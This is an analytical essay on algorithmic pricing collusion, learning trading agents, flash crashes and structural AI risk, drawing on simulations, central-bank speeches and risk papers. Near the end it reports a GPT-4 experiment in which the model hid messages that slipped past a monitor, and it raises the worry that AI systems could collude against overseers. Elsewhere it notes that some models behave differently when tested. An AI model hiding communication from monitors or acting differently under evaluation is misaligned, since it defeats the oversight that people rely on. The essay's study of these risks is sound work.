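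Dou and colleagues also report that collusion reduces liquidity, which they measure by how little of each random order the market maker has to keep. In the quiet market, the formulas imply that liquidity is about 30% lower than under competition. However, the market maker keeps less than a millionth of each order in either case, because the contrarians take nearly all the rest. The cost of trading, measured by how far an order moves the price, hardly changes, so the loss of accuracy is the more serious finding.

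Every gain in this market is someone else's loss, so neither the collusive nor the competitive outcome is Pareto-inferior to the other. The simulation leaves out the value of accurate prices to people who use them to decide where to invest.

It also takes the traders' knowledge as given. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites research suggesting that machine learning can make share prices more informative by extracting more from the available data. If better software found $12 of news where older software had found $9, the price would be $107 with the better software and collusion, compared with $106 with the older software. Learning programs could collude and still leave prices more accurate than before, although less accurate than they could be.

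Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues rule out in their abstract. The objection is fair for the learning bias, which they accept may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. It is less persuasive for the quiet market, where the programs do punish aggressive trading, and the label does not change how much the contrarians lose.

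### From the simulation to a trading desk

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one new asset a second, that would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. But Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first.

Training the programs separately would make price-trigger strategies harder to sustain, as it did collusion between Q-learning sellers, because the programs might treat different prices as suspicious. The learning bias should persist better against an unfamiliar program, since a program that has stopped placing large orders does not depend on a convention shared with its rival. The bias may therefore be the more realistic danger, even though it involves no threats and results only from poor learning.

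Little is known about how much real trading relies on programs that learn. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. There are some signs of adoption. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and some trading platforms offer bots based on it. Seers (2026) reports a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents, though that figure covers all tasks, not just trading. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

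### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learning traders could make prices less accurate, but they had no way to profit from a crash. In March 2026, Dou presented *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study, again with Goldstein and Ji, of programs that might profit from one. These programs use a version of Q-learning with added structure that helps them anticipate how today's trades will change later conditions. Their market includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and, according to Dou, arbitrageurs with only a limited ability to correct prices.

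Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $105, and only the speculators know. The price rises by $1 for every 100 contracts bought, net of sales. Trend followers buy 100 contracts for each dollar the price rose in the previous round.

| Round | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 500 | Do nothing | $105 |
| 2 | Hold | Buy 500 | $110 |
| 3 | Sell 500 | Buy 500 | $110 |
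| 4 | Do nothing | Do nothing | $105, once the news is public |

The speculators buy at $105 and sell at $110, for a profit of $2,500. The trend followers lose $5,000, half of it to the speculators and half to whoever sold to them in round 2. If the speculators had sold as soon as the price reached the true value, they would have earned nothing.

Goldstein reports that the planning programs learned to coordinate on a path like this without communicating. They bought together after a real increase in value, pushed the price above it and then sold. Goldstein's (2026) slides describe the end as a "crash-like reversal". Something like a price-trigger strategy keeps the programs from deviating, although Goldstein says that sustaining a whole price path takes more. The programs can also do the reverse, driving a price too low. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market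 Fragility* (2026) also describes the programs as manipulating trend followers.

This kind of crash would differ from the one in 2010, when a fund sold carelessly and fast traders protected themselves. Here the programs profit from both the bubble and the fall, so more careful risk limits at one firm would not remove the incentive. But the result depends heavily on the trend followers, who lose money in every cycle. Some would presumably change their strategy or run out of funds. Better-financed arbitrageurs would also sell at $110 and shrink the bubble.

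If people agreed to trade this way, a regulator would probably treat it as manipulation. Goldstein notes that regulators have looked for communication or intent, and that programs may produce the same pattern without either. A firm might escape blame the first time, but it could hardly claim ignorance after seeing its program repeatedly inflate prices and sell to trend followers.

Goldstein considers the simulations credible partly because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learner, which has only a table of numbers, but it can still behave differently in a market with more traders, longer-lived assets and changing rules. The premise is doubtful for newer systems, since Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

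### Language models and early withdrawals

Language-model agents might also herd, meaning many buy or sell together because they expect others to. One experiment tested this with withdrawals from a mutual fund, an investment pool that has to sell assets when investors ask for their money back.

Suppose an investor who leaves a fund early gets $100, while one who stays gets $110 if most others stay but $80 if most leave and force the fund to sell cheaply. Staying has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that most others will stay is more than two-thirds. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria, so small differences in how investors form expectations can have large effects.

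Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) published an interview about the experiment, which compared Q-learning investors with language-model investors. The Q-learners tended to overreact and withdraw too early, especially under uncertainty. The language models understood the game's structure better but held different beliefs about what would happen, so their behaviour was harder to predict and they coordinated less well.

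This kind of disagreement could help in a panic, because investors who expect different things are less likely to leave at the same moment. Counting on it would be unwise, though, because many funds could easily end up using the same model with similar instructions. In Lee's pricing experiment, every copy of one language model opened at exactly the same price. In other simulated markets, researchers have changed the size of a bubble just by changing the agents' prompts, which suggests that a firm's instructions may matter as much as its choice of model.

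In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was also running simulations to test for herding, and it rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden said in a June speech that the Bank was running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, but gave no results.

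### Warnings and kill switches

Central bankers warned about trading agents before most of this research appeared. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how AI models might threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's article of the same title, Hall warned that trading agents could collude in ways that escape detection or make markets more volatile, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

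In October 2025, however, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from the current use of AI in financial markets, though Hall still listed herding as a potential risk, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Thirteen months later, Hall warned again that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These statements are compatible because the 2025 statement was about how firms were using AI, while the warnings and the simulations are about what could happen if firms used it differently.

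In the June speech, Breeden said that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility, particularly if their goals drift away from what their owners or the public want. One possible safeguard is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Another is a market-wide mechanism, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented these as questions for the Bank's research, not as firm proposals.

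A market-wide halt could interrupt the fall at the end of a bubble, as existing circuit breakers are meant to do. It would not help with traders who hold back, because their caution makes prices move less than they should. Trading programs might also learn to sell before the halt begins, which would strengthen the magnet effect.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would keep the market open to everyone else, but it could remove buyers when sellers need them. In the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders at first bought from sellers, so stopping them early might have deepened the fall. An exchange would also have to know which orders came from learning agents, and Goldstein's account suggests that nobody outside the firms has that information.

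## What the cases share and whether they fit the idea of a shifted equilibrium

In all nine cases, automated agents mostly did what their owners had set them to do, and the result cost other people money or would have in a real market. In the crashes, some owners lost money too. The cases differ in nearly every other way that matters for judging risk.

| Case | Did the agents learn? | Was the outcome an equilibrium? | Who lost? | How fast? | Did it reverse? | Was anyone culpable? |
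|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Q-learning sellers | Yes | In half the sessions, by the original test | Buyers | 850,000 periods | No | Simulation only |
| Programs that raise prices without threats | Yes, often badly | Usually not | Buyers | From about 50 periods | No, unless a seller changes software | Only if a firm chose its error |
| German petrol stations | Unknown | Plausible but untested | Drivers | About a year | Not by the end of the data | Nobody shown to be |
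| Online repricers | Mostly not | Yes, in the models | Buyers | Hours to days | No, though some prices cycle | Arguably, makers of resetting software |
| Shared software for rents | Its models trained on pooled data | Unclear | Tenants | Years | Not by 2019 | Alleged, not admitted |
| Language-model sellers | They kept notes but did no further training | Doubtful for some models | Buyers | Under 300 periods | No | Simulation only |
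| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Not shown | Not the fall itself | Those who sold near the bottom | 14 minutes | Mostly, in about 20 minutes | A careless fund and, to a small degree, a spoofer |
| Flash events of 2014–2016 | Not shown | Not the moves themselves | Those who traded at the extremes | 40 seconds to 6 minutes | Mostly, within 10 minutes | Nobody identified |
| Simulated learning traders | Yes | Nearly, in quiet markets | Other investors | At least 20 million periods | No | Simulation only |

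None of the cases proves that independent programs learned to cause harm in a real market. Programs did learn harmful behavior in simulations, where no real people were affected. In the real markets, the programs followed fixed rules, competitors shared a supplier, or researchers could not see the software. The German petrol market comes closest, but a programmer may have written the crucial rule by hand.

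The sudden price moves mostly reversed within the hour, while the overcharges that built up over months lasted. The difference makes sense because anyone can see that a $40 share is cheap at one cent, and buying it pushes the price back up. But only a rival station can profit by undercutting an overcharge of 3 cents a litre, and its software may already have stopped doing that.

### Transfers, lost trade and the Pareto test

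In the two-seller market, raising both prices from 0.667 to 1 gives the sellers 0.111 more between them and costs the buyers 0.389, so the high price is not Pareto-inferior.

The harm has two parts. Buyers pay 0.333 more for the one unit they still purchase, which is a transfer to the sellers. They also give up a third of a unit that they would have bought at the old price. Those lost sales would have been worth 0.056 to the buyers and 0.222 to the sellers, so 0.278 of value disappears. Someone who cares only about the size of the economy would put the harm at 0.278, while a buyer such as a tenant or a driver would put it at 0.389, which is the extra 0.333 buyers pay plus the 0.056 they lose on the missing sales.

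Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, conflict and collusion. They define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some of the agents involved could have done better without making the others worse off. Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, at someone else's expense. If only the two sellers count, ordinary competition is a conflict by this definition, because both would rather charge the high price of 1, and charging it resolves the conflict. Teaching AI agents to cooperate in general could therefore make markets worse. These pricing programs fit the "secret" part of the definition of collusion less well, since most only respond to prices that everyone can see.

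The price cycles of resetting repricers and the race for faster trading connections do look Pareto-inferior. According to a Richmond Fed summary of the research, competition doesn't remove the opportunities for sniping, so firms keep investing in speed and investors bear the cost.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at a single price about every 100 milliseconds. Suppose one firm sees price changes 3 milliseconds before another. At present it wins every race. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, its lead matters only if an auction closes during those 3 milliseconds, which happens 3% of the time. The prize of 10 in the earlier example shrinks to about 0.3, so no firm would pay 3 for the faster connection. The rule changes what firms do by making speed less valuable, even though they remain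 just as selfish.

### The crash and the market that allowed it

The 2010 flash crash was too brief to be an equilibrium, but the thin market that made it possible can be one, because no firm gains by being the only one to keep spare capacity or give up its fast connection. Min and Borch describe the flash crashes since 2010 as smaller but frequent, which suggests that the market has stayed thin.

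However, the thin market is an AI-shifted equilibrium only if automation made it thinner at the moment a large order arrives. The model of Budish and colleagues gives some support for this, because in it the race for speed leaves investors with thinner markets and a wider gap between buying and selling prices. But the model compares continuous trading with batch auctions, not with the slower and more expensive human intermediaries whom the fast traders replaced.

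A market that occasionally crashes may also be better for most investors than a safer one where trading costs more. Suppose automation saves investors 0.01% on every trade, and once in 500 days a crash makes a twentieth of that day's trades 3% worse. Over the 500 days, the savings come to 5% of an average day's trading and the crash costs 0.15%. These figures are invented, and the savings and losses don't always go to the same people. But a crash alone doesn't show that investors would be better off without the programs.

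### New equilibria, old ones and none at all

Automation can create a new equilibrium or move a market to one that already existed, and each claim needs different evidence. Unequal repricing speed is the clearest example of a new equilibrium, because restoring equal speed brings back the old price, at least in the model.

By contrast, two patient sellers who set prices by hand could already sustain either 0.667 or 1. Software that raises their price from 0.667 to 1 only moves them between existing equilibria. German petrol may be an example, since stations could see every rival's price for about four years before the software spread. The price data cannot settle the question, because a new equilibrium can have the same price as one that was already possible.

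Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium, even when each has learned a sensible convention. Hammond and colleagues showed this with language models that decide how a car should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Together, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

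Q-learning sellers also had difficulty with partners they had not trained with. Such incompatibility can delay an ambulance, but among the sellers it helped the public by disrupting collusion and lowering prices.

Several of the nine cases also involve agents that did not reach an equilibrium, including the two booksellers, the sellers who misjudge demand and many of the Q-learning pairs.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A regulator can undo a new equilibrium by removing whatever created it, such as the difference in speed. If software has selected a bad equilibrium that was already possible, the regulator has to move everyone to a better one and keep them there. One forced price cut would probably not be enough, since the Q-learning sellers returned to their old price within about seven periods. If the sellers are making a mistake, better software may solve the problem,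 though a far-sighted firm might prefer not to correct it.

### How writers on AI risk use the cases

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three groups. Some begin with existing pressures, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model. Others begin with an AI system, such as a recommendation algorithm that polarises voters. The rest are feedback loops, in which each side's response makes the other's worse.

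The 2010 crash began with the fund's program, which worked as designed and sped itself up. The crash therefore fits Kilian's third group better than it fits Kilian's own description. Kilian cites it as a reminder that isolated system failures can spread quickly, and recommends backups and ways of shutting systems down. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the crash more accurately, attributing it partly to interactions between algorithms that were each working as intended.

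*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) is about programs that interact without their owners knowing what other programs are running. Chiodo and Müller compare this to a dinner where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on it, so the guest kept eating until someone explained. The $23.7 million book fits the comparison well. The crash fits less well, because Chiodo and Müller say a small trader's false orders helped trigger it, which the available estimates make unlikely.

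Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, states the idea most generally in the online post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue to its end no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

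In Critch's main story about AI, companies automate to keep up with their competitors. Those that keep human managers are too slow and fall behind. Eventually the automated firms trade mostly with each other, and people depend on them too heavily to stop them, even as the firms use up the land, water and air that people need. Critch also tells a version in which engineers are replaced before managers and another in which banks adapt, and both end the same way.

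In *TASRA*, Critch and Stuart Russell cite the 2010 crash as a real example of harm for which no one was primarily responsible. They add that people could reverse the damage afterwards, but that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control. Prices collapsed in minutes, but the shift of so much trading to machines had taken years. The paper grants that the crash caused no deaths and no loss of human autonomy.

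Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated agents that each worked as intended have together caused harm that none of their owners sought.
2. Competition led firms to adopt these agents, and no single firm could have prevented the outcome by holding back.
3. Competition will put more capable agents in charge of more important things.
4. Some of the resulting harms will therefore be much larger, and perhaps permanent, even if every agent is safe when tested alone.

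### The steps that are missing

The cases support the first step reasonably well, but the second holds only for some of them. The race for speed is agent-agnostic in Critch's sense, because any firm that dropped out would leave its profits to another. The thin market is too, because it would still have been vulnerable to the next careless seller if the fund had never existed. High prices are more fragile. In German markets with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only when every station had the pricing software, so one station without it was apparently enough to keep them down. Replacing one of a pair of colluding Q-learners with one that the other did not train with also usually ends the collusion, at least for a while.

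The fourth step follows from the third only if harm grows with capability, and the evidence for that is mixed. A more capable program is better at colluding, but also at recognizing when colluding is less profitable than competing. In simulations, the planning programs could create bubbles that simpler traders could not. But GPT-5.2 earned a smaller share of monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, and sellers who misjudge demand would charge less if they understood it better.

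Extending the argument beyond markets also requires a reason to expect the same incentives there. Hammond and colleagues worry, for example, that AI systems might collude against their overseers, since many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one system check another. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4, without being trained to do so, hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. This shows some ability to collude, but the pricing programs also had an incentive to collude, because high prices raised the profit they were maximising. A system rewarded for catching another's mistakes has the opposite incentive, unless its designers have made a serious error or it has acquired goals of its own.

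Even without these extra steps, the pricing cases support one conclusion about AI safety, that a pricing agent can serve its owner faithfully and still hurt the owner's customers. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its deployer is not enough when the deployers' interests diverge.

### Cartels and crashes without computers

Price fixing and market crashes both predate automation. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%, about four times as far as US indices fell in the worst minutes of the 2010 flash crash. It took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. Many institutions were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell more index futures as prices fell. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people in a trading pit carried out most of the futures trades.

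Portfolio insurance in 1987 tied sales to falling prices, whereas the fund's program in 2010 tied them to rising volume. In both cases, selling could trigger more selling. A crash can therefore happen at human speed when many people follow similar rules. The 1929 crash happened without machines, though the 1987 crash did involve them to some extent.

One can reply that machines make these outcomes easier, faster or more common, even if people can also produce them without machines. The German petrol study supports this for prices, because it compared stations that had the software with stations that did not. There is much less evidence for crashes. Everyone trades in the same market, so there is no algorithm-free group for comparison, and older records may have missed falls that lasted less than a minute. Automation has clearly made some crashes faster, but nobody has shown that it has made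 them more harmful, and the comparison with 1987 suggests that it has not.

### Were the programs of 2010 AI?

The fund's program followed a single rule about volume and hardly counts as artificial intelligence on any current definition. But if structural risk comes from interaction, the program's simplicity strengthens the case in one way, because it shows that agents don't have to be clever to do damage together.

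The program's simplicity also weakens the case as evidence about advanced AI. A crash caused by simple programs doesn't show that more capable ones will cause a bigger crash. The fund's program kept selling as buyers withdrew, when almost any human trader would have stopped to ask why, and a language model might have too. Hammond and colleagues argue more carefully that agents that adapt to each other can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different result. They find this in mathematical models of learning, where it becomes more common as the number of agents grows, but as of early 2025 they knew of no example among the most advanced AI systems.

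They also suggest that a handful of AI models may come to make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look different from outside. The agents might then all sell at the same moment. The newer evidence supports this concern, since every copy of one model opened at exactly the same price in the four-seller experiment. The 2010 crash is weak evidence either way, because different firms were running different private programs.

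### Small losses, and people who could have prevented them

A critic could add that none of this was a catastrophe. *TASRA* puts the market value lost in the 2010 flash crash at more than $1 trillion, but the market recovered most of it within minutes, and few investors had sold in the meantime. By the estimate given earlier, even the fund lost less than 1/4,000 of that amount.

The objection is half right for pricing. Overcharges are bounded, because customers eventually buy less or go elsewhere, but they aren't reversible in the way a crash is. Most drivers never get back what they overpaid for petrol, and a small rent increase across millions of flats can cost tenants more than a billion dollars a year without becoming front-page news. If the cases are a model for larger risks, the slow pricing cases may be the better one, since they continued for years and most of the people who paid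 didn't know they were being overcharged.

The remaining objection is that calling a harm structural lets people off too lightly. In a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a reader objected to the word "accident" for a car company's decision to make its vehicles less safe so that they would look better. The reader thought the people involved must have realised what they were risking. A co-author replied, largely agreeing, and described most disasters as some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

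*Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* makes a similar argument about existential risk from AI. It describes most of this risk as structural, "like climate change", but also treats reckless and negligent deployment as a likely contributor. These claims are compatible because bad incentives can explain why so many firms behave carelessly without excusing any one of them.

The objection works against the conclusion that nobody is to blame. It is weaker against the claim that removing one wrongdoer would have changed little. It also shifts some of the blame to those who set the rules. No trading firm could introduce batch auctions or price bands for the whole market alone, but exchanges and regulators could. After May 2010 they could hardly say they had no warning, and they did introduce price bands. A competition authority that has read the German petrol study now has less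 excuse for not asking which stations share a supplier.

### What limited the damage

*TASRA*'s remark that people reversed the damage in 2010 is only partly right. Trading paused automatically, and prices recovered because buyers came back. People's role was to cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. Still, the underlying point is good, because the market had several protections that other systems may lack.

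Chiodo and Müller give the example of electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company calculates that 2 a.m. is the cheapest time to run them because demand is low, so they all switch the devices on at once. The surge could cause a spreading blackout, and might also cut the communications needed to switch the devices off. Critch imagines something worse, a "flash war" between two countries whose automated systems monitor each other's weapons and retaliate at the first sign of attack, so that one false alarm would be enough to start it.

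| What helped in 2010 | Electricity grid | Two states with automated retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing for a few seconds did almost no harm | Cutting the power is itself the harm | Each side may fear that a pause leaves it defenceless |
| Exchanges could cancel trades | Engineers can restore power, but not undo what its loss caused | Nobody can recall an explosion |
| Outsiders profited by buying at low prices | Power stations on standby can help if they have warning | Other countries have little time to intervene |
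| Regulators had authority over everyone involved | Usually true within one country | No authority stands above both states |

Critch notes that putting people in the loop might not prevent the war if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better detectors would make a false alarm less likely, but the policy of answering threats with threats would remain. A slower war would at least give someone a chance to propose peace.

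The crash is weak evidence that automated agents will cause a catastrophe, but somewhat better evidence about the safeguards needed to stop one. Hammond and colleagues suggest pausing systems when their behaviour crosses certain thresholds, returning to earlier strategies, and controlling when different agents update. Chiodo and Müller want public registers of algorithms and licences for those who deploy them. They reason that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems. 100 programs form 4,950 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so halving the number of programs removes about three-quarters of the pairs.

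Having fewer programs would not have prevented the price spiral of the book about flies, which involved only two, and German petrol margins rose most in markets with two or three stations. A register would be more useful there, since it could show which competitors use the same software. But all these measures depend on a body with the power to inspect and stop all the agents involved. Stock markets already had such a body in 2010, whereas two hostile states would have to create one together before they needed it.
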